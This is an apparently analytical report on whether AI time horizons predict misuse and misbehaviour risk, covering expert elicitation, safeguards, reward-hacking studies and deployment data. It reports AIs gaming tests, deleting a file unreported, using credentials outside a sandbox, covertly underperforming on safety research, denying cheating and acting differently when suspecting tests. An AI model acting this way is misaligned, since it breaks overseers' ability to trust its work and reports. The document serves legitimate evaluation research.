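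Some analysts use expert judgement to estimate rates of harm from test scores. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, developed this approach for cyber misuse in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), and then in a fuller model, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

For each attack scenario in the fuller model, the analysts first estimate the risk without AI, drawing on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They then estimate how each factor in the scenario changes with an AI's benchmark results. Human experts contribute through a Delphi process, in which they typically answer separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The analysts also compare the experts' estimates with ones produced by AIs. They combine the estimates in a Bayesian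 network, which specifies how the probability of each factor depends on the others, and sample from it at random to get a range for the total harm.

An invented example shows how analysts can turn a benchmark score into a probability for one parameter. Suppose that attackers of moderate skill get a foothold in 100 company networks a year and reach valuable data in 20 of them. The analysts ask five experts what the success rate would be if the attackers had an AI that passes half the tasks in a hacking benchmark. The experts answer 25%, 30%, 40%, 55% and 75%, which average 45%, so predicted data thefts rise from 20 to 45 a year.

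The highest answer is three times the lowest, and such differences multiply when a scenario has several parameters. With four parameters like this one, if one expert were the most pessimistic on all four and another the most optimistic, the first expert's total would be 81 times the second's. If the experts' disagreements on the four parameters were unrelated, the comparable range would be about ninefold. Analysts therefore need to record which expert gave which answer, not just the range for each parameter.

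A horizon measured on hacking tasks could replace the benchmark in these questions. It would also simplify the experts' job, because they could estimate how long the step takes a skilled intruder instead of judging what a 50% benchmark score means for an attacker. The probability of success would then come from the AI's success curve. For an AI with an 8-hour hacking horizon and a β of 0.6, a step that takes a person 6 hours gives a 56% chance of success. If the experts' estimates of the human time ranged from 3 to 12 hours, the chance would range from 70% down to 41%. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a fourfold difference in the time estimates would change the probability by a factor of only 1.7.

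Part of that narrowing would be unjustified. The curve gives an average for tasks of a given length, and any particular step may be much easier or harder for an AI. It also describes an AI working alone, whereas the experts in the example were judging an attacker helped by an AI. They would still have to estimate what the attacker adds and what the defenders prevent.

METR's general horizon is a weaker substitute because an expert who knew only that figure would have to guess how well the AI's software skills carry over to hacking, and the developer may have removed hacking material from its training. AISI measures horizons on cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute cut its estimate of these horizons' doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. When capability grows that fast, a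 horizon is more practical than a fixed benchmark. Experts can give estimates for horizons of 8, 40 and 200 hours in one sitting, and analysts can use them for later AIs, whereas estimates tied to a benchmark stop being useful once AIs pass all of it.

Expert estimates and regressions can also be combined. A regression needs counts of harm, which hardly exist for the worst attacks, and experts can estimate a starting level where counts are missing. But if experts also estimate the slope, the resulting relation between horizon and risk reflects their beliefs, and analysts shouldn't treat it as evidence that the horizon predicts risk.

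### Safeguards, access and defenders

Even a perfect measure of harmful capability would give only an upper limit on how often attempts succeed. The actual rate also depends on whether the AI helps when asked, who can use it and how well the targets defend themselves.

Refusals already affect the results of the replication study. The success rates above exclude runs in which the AI refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40 runs, and its rate falls from 81% to 72%. Counting refusals widens the gap between the two AIs from a factor of 2.4 to almost 5, a change with no obvious connection to their time horizons.

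AISI found almost no relation between an AI's capability and how well its safeguards resist attacks. Scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions explained about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into their defences. An expert needed 10 minutes to get around the biology safeguards of one AI, and over 7 hours for another released six months later.

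Better safeguards can outweigh greater capability for some harms and not for others. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As a rough illustration, suppose these figures apply to attacks like those in CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%. An attempt would get past the safeguards and succeed about 11% of the time with the older AI and 5% with the newer one, so the risk per attempt would roughly halve. For an attack as hard as Zero Energy, the same calculation gives zero for the older AI and 8.5% for the newer one. Pooling easy and hard attacks in one regression would hide these opposite changes in risk.

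These percentages are per attempt, and attackers can rephrase a request and try again. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every AI it has tested. Safeguards matter even less for open AIs, whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove refusals with further training. In the replication study, Qwen3.6-27B, an open AI that runs on a single data-centre processor, succeeded as often as GPT-5.4. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open AIs were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. For harms that an open AI can cause, a developer's safeguards may therefore delay the risk by months.

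Defenders can also limit an AI's success rate. AISI says its ranges have lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts. If a security team had a 10% chance of catching the intruder at each of ten stages, an AI that never made a mistake would succeed only 35% of the time, and one that had a 95% chance of completing each stage would succeed 21% of the time. Once AIs are reliable at every stage, longer horizons hardly raise the success rate, and a line fitted to earlier AIs' results would predict far too much growth.

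The number of attacks can keep growing after the success rate has levelled off. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 23 attempts with the first and 60 with the second. A regression on the success rate would show no difference between the two models, so predicting total harm requires a separate forecast of the number of attempts.

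## Controlled tests of misbehaviour across AIs

In propensity tests, researchers give an AI an ordinary task that leaves open a way to cheat or overstep its limits, and count how often it does so. A literature search found no study that regresses misbehaviour on time horizon. The available studies relate misbehaviour to other measures of capability or compare a few AIs on the same test, and their results are mixed.

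### Reward hacking on longer programming tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features in the way a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check that the program can join two tables and that it can group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The written specification already requires everything in the hidden tests, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. The paper measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

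Over about 2,000 runs, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, or 8 points per doubling. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size predicts the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21. More capable AIs, as measured by MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps.

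Both findings can hold because task length and capability are separate variables. An analyst can include both:

log-odds(propensity) = a + b·log2(horizon) + c·log2(task length)

Here b is negative if more capable AIs cheat less on the same task, and c is positive if all AIs cheat more on longer tasks. As an invented example, suppose that each doubling of the horizon cuts the odds of cheating by 20%, each doubling of task length raises them by 50%, and people give each AI tasks half as long as its horizon.

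| Horizon | Length of the tasks people give it | Cheating rate on a fixed 1-hour task | Cheating rate on the tasks people give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| 32 hours | 16 hours | 2.1% | 9.8% |

Each new AI behaves better than the last on a fixed task, but a regression that pools the AIs, each tested on its own tasks, shows cheating almost doubling. With the horizon as the only covariate, the fitted slope is b + c. That slope correctly forecasts cheating per run as long as people keep lengthening tasks at the same pace, but it gives the wrong answer when deciding whether to replace an old AI with a new one for the same job.

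SpecBench is weaker evidence about propensity than its definition of reward hacking suggests, because Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. In one blatant case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together, which the paper does not consider deliberate. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason.

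Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that the agent's program failed. The gap's correlation with MMLU is therefore largely a correlation between two measures of competence. A gap can also arise from flaws that few people would call misbehaviour. For example, a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under constant human supervision, without ever seeing SpecBench, had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones, which its development tests had never covered.

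The agent's software can also contribute to cheating. In the compiler task, an earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between attempts selected the table of stored answers instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. Attributing this outcome to the AI's propensity would partly measure the search program.

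SpecBench is therefore more useful for predicting accidents. It suggests that faults that pass the user's checks become more common as tasks get longer and less common as AIs improve. Whether the total number of these faults rises depends on how quickly people give AIs longer tasks.

### Three AIs in opposite orders

An earlier study, in an appendix to SpecBench, tested three AIs on two fixed sets of optimisation problems: the 43 tasks in Kernel-Bench, which involve speeding up code for graphics processors, and 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. The study counted a result as reward hacking if it improved the score the agent could see but not the score on a hidden, more realistic evaluation.

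| AI | Hacking rate on Kernel-Bench | Hacking rate on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The order of the three AIs on one test is the exact reverse of their order on the other. Whatever their horizons are, a positive rank correlation between horizon and hacking on one test means an equally strong negative one on the other, so no single slope could predict both columns.

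The reversal may be partly due to chance, because the ALE-Bench rates are imprecise, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate has a margin of 19 points either way. This definition of hacking also includes honest work that happened to suit only the visible examples. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat one test as a measure of an AI's general tendency to cheat.

On Kernel-Bench, the hacking rate depended more on how long the agent worked than on which AI it used. The share of hacked results rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100, almost quadrupling the odds of hacking. Between the AIs with the highest and lowest rates, the odds differed by a factor of 2.2. If evaluators give AIs with longer horizons more steps, as they may need to on longer tasks, they will raise those AIs' hacking rates even if the AIs themselves don't differ.

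### A fixed test with more AIs

The security firm Gray Swan runs a larger test of reward hacking, in which 20 AIs face the same 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

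The table gives the rates for six of the AIs. Gemini 4 Neon's rate comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the rest come from an InternetUA news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| AI | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
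| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

None of these six AIs has a horizon on TH1.1, so their rates can't be paired with horizons from that suite. The rates still show how much variation a covariate would have to explain. The odds of cheating are about 200 times higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash than for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a slope of 0.35 per doubling of the horizon in the log-odds equation, which corresponds to a k of 0.5 for rare events, a difference that large would require about 15 doublings, which is about how much METR's longest horizon has grown since GPT-2.

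Rates of misbehaviour seem to depend a good deal on the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the AIs with the lowest rates. According to InternetUA, open AIs from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed ones, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were even worse. Even within one company, rates can differ greatly. Google DeepMind's two AIs in the table differ by a factor of 19 in their odds of cheating, and the newer one, Gemini 4 Neon, cheats less. It may also be more capable than Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which case we can't tell from this pair alone whether the difference comes from capability or from a change in training.

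Small differences between the rates mean little with 25 scenarios. An AI that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, close to that of the two Claude models. An AI that cheated only once, in one of five runs of a single scenario, would have a rate of 0.8%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models, but not for the gap between the Claude models and Grok 4.7.

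Measuring horizons for all 20 AIs would allow a proper regression, but probably not a precise one. If the horizons have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, and AIs with equal horizons typically differ by a factor of 4.5 in their odds of cheating, the 95% range for the slope would extend about 0.48 either side of the estimate. With an estimate of zero, each doubling of the horizon could still multiply the odds by anything from 0.62 to 1.6. That range includes a k of 0.5, and it would be wider if AIs from the same developer behave alike.

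### Large changes from one AI to the next

Anthropic's tests of its own AIs show that a misbehaviour rate can fall quickly. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

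OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found a change in the other direction. It compared AIs' performance on matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and some as research to make AIs more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier AI, showed essentially no difference.

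No single slope fits both cases. The odds of leaving the sandbox fell 20-fold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5.2's horizon were twice as long as Mythos 5's, the log-odds equation would have a slope of -3.0. With that slope, an AI with half of Mythos 5's horizon would leave the sandbox in 93% of scenarios, one with a quarter of it in 99.6%, and one with twice Mythos 5.2's horizon in 0.16%. It is hard to believe that much weaker AIs would leave the sandbox almost every time, so the fall seems much more likely to be the result of something Anthropic changed.

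For OpenAI's two AIs, the slope would have to be positive, and it has no finite value if GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to underperform was really zero. A slope near zero might fit the two companies' results on average, but it would be off by a large factor for each company. There are too few AIs to test a separate slope for each company.

The tests also measure different behaviours, so an analyst shouldn't pool their rates. Evaluators would have to run both tests on several AIs from both companies to find out whether each behaviour has its own relation to the horizon.

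### When cheating changes the measured horizon

An AI's time horizon depends on which tasks it passes, and it can pass a task by cheating. Time horizon and misbehaviour rate can therefore be correlated because of how the tasks are scored, even if skill has no effect on misbehaviour.

In June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public AI it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the AI exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats the cheating runs.

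| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range | Predicted rate of harm if k is 0.5, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1 |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.5 |
| Count them as passes | over 270 hours | not given | over 4.9 |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing AIs. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong AI, so it was not a neutral solution.

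Scoring cheating runs as either passes or failures can create a false relationship between time horizon and cheating rate. Suppose two AIs are equally good at honest work and would each pass half of all 8-hour tasks. One cheats on 5% of its runs and the other on 20%, regardless of whether it could have done the task honestly. If cheating counts as a pass, their success rates on these tasks become 52.5% and 60%. With a β of 0.6, this gives horizons of about 9.0 and 12.8 hours. If cheating counts as a failure, the success rates are 47.5% and 40%, and the horizons are about 7.1 and 5.0 hours. Under the first rule, the odds of cheating would appear to rise about 20-fold with each doubling of the horizon. Under the second, which is METR's usual rule, they would appear to fall just as steeply.

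Cheating is common enough for this to matter. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 AIs on 23 hacking tasks and checked every run for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. On average, the AIs passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. If METR's success curve applied to these tasks, with a β of 0.6, that difference would more than double the average horizon. The effect varied greatly between AIs, with some pass rates inflated as much as fivefold, so it could distort a risk regression in a way that a uniform doubling would not.

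Rescoring depends on finding the cheating. METR uses AIs, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any scores. METR's earlier *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains how it searched the runs of o3. On the open-ended research tasks, staff looked for unusually high scores. They then read every run in three task families where they had found cheating, and found far more of it, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left no high score. Many results on HCAST tasks are just a pass or a fail, so staff couldn't look for unusually high scores there and used another AI to read the runs. Both methods also flagged many runs that contained no cheating.

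Undetected cheating distorts the regression because it lengthens the AI's measured horizon (METR counts the run as a real pass) and lowers its recorded rate of misbehaviour. If stronger AIs cheat more skilfully, the regression could show misbehaviour falling as horizons grow when it is only becoming harder to detect.

When METR prepared TH1.1, it also revised or removed some tasks that had been easy to reward-hack. This makes the horizons more trustworthy but gives AIs fewer opportunities to cheat, so an analyst can't compare cheating rates on TH1 with those on TH1.1. The simplest remedy for all these problems is to measure misbehaviour on different tasks from those that determine the horizon, and to use horizons from tasks on which cheating is difficult.

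### More ways to cheat, or different training

Longer horizons could plausibly lead to more misbehaviour, because an AI can exploit a flaw in a test only if it can find the flaw and work out how to use it. Hiding code in a submission to reveal the tests takes considerable skill, and a weak AI might never think of it or might try and fail. Results from the 22 AIs in Kouremetis's study suggest that the number of ways an AI can cheat matters. When the instructions forbade cheating more strictly, the AIs that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the computers that ran the test. An AI without the skill to probe those computers would have had fewer alternatives.

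But a capable AI also has less need to cheat, because it can do more tasks honestly. The rate of misbehaviour is roughly the chance that the AI finds a way to misbehave multiplied by the chance that it then does so. Suppose an AI misbehaves half the times it finds a way to, and greater skill raises its chance of finding one from 10% to 40% and then to 90%. Its rate of misbehaviour rises from 5% to 20% and then to 45%. Further gains in skill can raise the rate to at most 50%. If the developer then trains the AI to misbehave only one time in 20 when it finds a way, the rate falls to 4.5%, lower than when the AI was weakest.

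This would explain why the horizon may be informative among weak AIs and much less so among strong ones. Once AIs can find most of the routes in a test, the remaining differences between them come mainly from their training and instructions. Skill could matter again if the routes were new and harder, for example because developers had fixed the flaws that current AIs exploit.

Instructions alone can have a large effect. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest anti-cheating wording reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, which lowered the odds by a factor of about 5.3. With a slope of 0.35, the horizon would have to double almost five times to change the odds by as much. But four AIs cheated more under some of the anti-cheating instructions. In SpecBench's earlier study, asking agents to review their own work after each apparent improvement reduced hacking on Kernel-Bench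 from 78.5% to 59.1%, but increased it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Further training can change rates even more. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%, a 27-fold increase in the odds. They cite another in which training data with 1% cheating examples led to severe reward hacking once reinforcement learning began. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

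These results don't rule out the horizon as a predictor, because reinforcement learning also makes AIs more capable. If developers lengthen horizons mainly through more reinforcement learning, and that training also teaches AIs to cheat, then the horizon would predict cheating fairly well without causing it. It would stop doing so as soon as a developer found a way to train for skill without rewarding cheating. Anthropic's 20-fold reduction between two Mythos models may show how suddenly this can happen.

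### Predicting misbehaviour from training data

If training has more influence than skill, the training data might be a better covariate than the horizon. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested whether the effect of training on misbehaviour could be predicted in advance. The researchers further trained copies of 17 AIs on up to 32 datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Some datasets contained subtle faults, such as business advice that flatters the user, and others contained only sound answers. Before and after training, the researchers measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. For each kind, the AI answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times, and each question had one answer that counted as misbehaviour.

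A logistic regression forecasts the probability that a given kind of misbehaviour will increase by more than it does after harmless training. It has four inputs. The first is a score for how strongly the dataset encourages that kind of misbehaviour, which one AI assigns using another AI's report on any harmful patterns in the data. The second is the highest such score across all kinds of misbehaviour. The third is how often that kind of misbehaviour increased in past training runs, and the fourth is how often the AI being trained chose the bad answers beforehand.

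Chen and colleagues fitted the regression to the 12 weaker AIs and tested it on the five most capable ones, using datasets that were also left out of the fitting. Given one case in which misbehaviour increased and one in which it didn't, the regression gave the case with the increase a higher probability 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the inputs that come from reading the data, the figure fell to 74%. A regression on the horizon would need to pass the same kind of test, since it would also predict the behaviour of stronger AIs from weaker ones. Chen and colleagues' regression did so without any measure of capability, and only one of its four inputs depends on the AI.

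The researchers also estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in whether misbehaviour increased. The dataset accounted for 33%, the AI for 19% and the kind of misbehaviour for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of AI and dataset, and from random error. Capability is only one of the ways the AIs differed, so on its own it can account for at most the AI's 19%, though it might also explain some of the combinations.

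These shares depend on the choice of datasets. The researchers deliberately included very good and very bad ones, which makes data look more important than it would if every developer checked its data carefully. The study also covers only small amounts of extra training and multiple-choice answers, not the large-scale reinforcement learning that seems to cause much of the reward hacking in frontier AIs. When the researchers used their forecasts to remove harmful examples from a real dataset, it was unclear whether the AI behaved any better in long conversations.

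One of their results is weak evidence that capability makes AIs less susceptible. Training on the same ordinary conversations raised the average rate of bad answers by 2.1 percentage points in the weakest of four AIs, by 1.3 points in each of the middle two, and by at most 0.02 points in the strongest. If the four AIs were ordered at random, a decline at least this consistent would appear about one time in six.

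Outside analysts can't easily use training data as a covariate, because developers rarely publish the data for their best AIs. Measuring a horizon requires only access to the finished AI. But an evaluator with that access can also test for misbehaviour directly, and running 25 scenarios takes far less work than the roughly 1,000 runs used to estimate a horizon. If a behaviour occurs in several percent of opportunities, evaluators have little reason to predict its rate when they can measure it. A covariate would be more useful for behaviour too rare to appear in a test, but these tests provide no evidence about whether the horizon predicts such behaviour.

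### AIs that suspect a test

A measured rate is only useful if the AI would behave the same way outside the test. An AI that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would lower its measured rate. Suppose several AIs all misbehave at 10% of opportunities when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the weakest AI suspects a test in 20% of scenarios and the strongest in 80%, their measured rates are 8% and 2%. A regression would show misbehaviour falling steeply with horizon, even though all the AIs would behave equally badly in use.

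METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. That awareness evidently didn't stop the AI from cheating, so suspicion of being tested doesn't always improve behaviour. Suspicion might even worsen behaviour if the AI decides that breaking a rule in a test has no real consequences. The news site Forkast also reports that in one assessment by Apollo, an AI safety organisation, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to guess what the evaluators were measuring and was completely wrong in about 70% of samples. Evaluators therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that it lowers the misbehaviour rate by a fixed amount.

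Asking an AI whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five AIs in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Evaluators could compare misbehaviour rates between runs with and without signs that the AI suspected a test, but an AI may be suspicious without writing it down.

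Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox results could reflect models getting better at recognising tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2, which had the lowest rate, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Chen and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly retrain an AI after finding a fault may fit it to the tests that revealed the fault, or teach it to hide the behaviour.

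METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. If future AIs misbehave much less in tests, METR may become more worried, since the AIs might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell this from a real improvement, and those who test an AI shortly before its release don't usually have it.

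## Records from AIs in use

An AI doing real work has less reason to suspect a test, so records from ordinary use avoid one of the main weaknesses of controlled tests. These records can show how well AIs do the tasks people actually give them and, in principle, how often the AIs cause harm. OpenAI's published records of success are unusually detailed, but its records of harm are much less so.

### Success on delegated research

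OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents complete the tasks its researchers delegate to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers choose these tasks by delegating them, and the human times are estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which introduced an earlier version of these figures in September, says that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded. It covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI can determine. Excluding the others could change the success rate a lot. If the outcome were uncertain for 40 of every 100 tasks, a 46% success rate among the other 60 would be compatible with an overall rate anywhere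 from 28% to 68%.

The trend also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents complete 70% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve. If routine tasks grow from 22% to 60% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, the same increase that OpenAI found. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes part of that effect, but tasks of the same length can still become harder. OpenAI cautions that the November figures don't isolate changes in capability.

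Success rates vary widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks writing code to run finished AIs for users. The odds of success differ by a factor of 11. If both kinds of task took people equally long, a β of 0.6 would imply a horizon 16 times as long for monitoring as for writing this code. Monitoring tasks may well take people less time, in which case the true ratio is smaller.

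Many successes also depend on human help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4- to 8-hour tasks. A person who steps in to correct an agent may also stop it before it does damage, so a hazard rate measured on supervised work could be too low for agents that run alone.

The table's two rows allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon. The estimate assumes that success follows METR's curve and that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the groups' time ranges.

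| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness β | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% horizon is much less reliable than the 50% horizon because the data come from tasks at least seven times as long as the 80% horizon. If agents had done slightly worse in October, completing 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been higher, at 24 minutes.

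OpenAI says that its agents, under human direction, can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 50% horizon of about two hours. Extending the October curve to tasks of 24 working hours gives an unaided success rate of about one in six.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In November, Naam compared horizons converted from the ECI with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on the same AIs, at 80% success, and calculated ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam attributes these gaps to benchmarks favouring tasks that are more clear-cut than real work.

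Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document that describes the AI and its evaluations. Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the rough estimate of 13 to 16 minutes above. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AIs are automating some parts of the work with humans still involved.

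The ratio of 33 compares an AI's converted horizon with the same AI's record at work, while the ratio of 133 compares the frontier with work that may have used weaker AIs. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the gap quadrupled. The ratio of 33 is the relevant one for a risk regression, which needs both measurements for each AI.

Naam's post lists three objections to the comparison, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Conversion magnifies small errors, which could explain part of the factor of 33. But a large gap remains without the ECI. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon on TH2 is a working week, around 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes estimated from OpenAI's October data. The true ratio for Astra may be lower if researchers also used weaker AIs that month.

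Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain much of the 133-fold gap with the frontier, but not a 33-fold gap for OpenAI's own AIs. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable detail; the nearest equivalent is an index of who leads its AI research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. The index can't be converted into a horizon because leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and because Claude supplied some of the ratings.

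The remaining objection is that researchers sometimes delegate tasks nobody could do, such as fixing a fault in a system the agent can't access. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, that would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 7. The gap at 50% success is much harder to explain this way, so it is the better one to use.

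### A constant gap or a growing one

If benchmark horizons were always 33 times real-work horizons, the gap would not affect risk predictions. Nor would a gap that grew by the same factor with each doubling of the benchmark horizon, but a less regular gap would cause errors. For example, the invented AIs have benchmark horizons of 2, 8 and 32 hours. If harm follows the real-work horizon with a k of 0.5, and the gap is 33-fold for the first two AIs but 66-fold for the third, the regression predicts 40 events in 10,000 runs for the third AI when the true figure is 28.

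The gap looks fairly similar for OpenAI and Google. If k is 0.5, using a ratio of 41 when the correct one is 33 would change a predicted rate by only 11%. However, this comparison covers only two companies, and they may judge success differently.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. The March and October figures give some support to this. A benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 3.8-fold in seven months. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so the gap at that threshold widened by a factor of about 1.5. Its 80% horizon barely grew, which suggests that the gap there doubled or tripled. However, the two-point change in the October data that raised the 80% horizon to 24 minutes would remove much of that difference.

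If a risk estimate has a k of 0.5 and the gap widens by a factor of 1.5 after the analyst fits the line, the prediction will be about 20% too high. If the gap triples, the prediction will be about 70% too high. Neither error is large compared with the uncertainty from small event counts, but the error would grow if the gap kept widening for several years. Once companies publish success rates for each AI instead of for all their agents together, an analyst can check for this by fitting the regression with both kinds of horizon.

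### The incident disclosures of 2026

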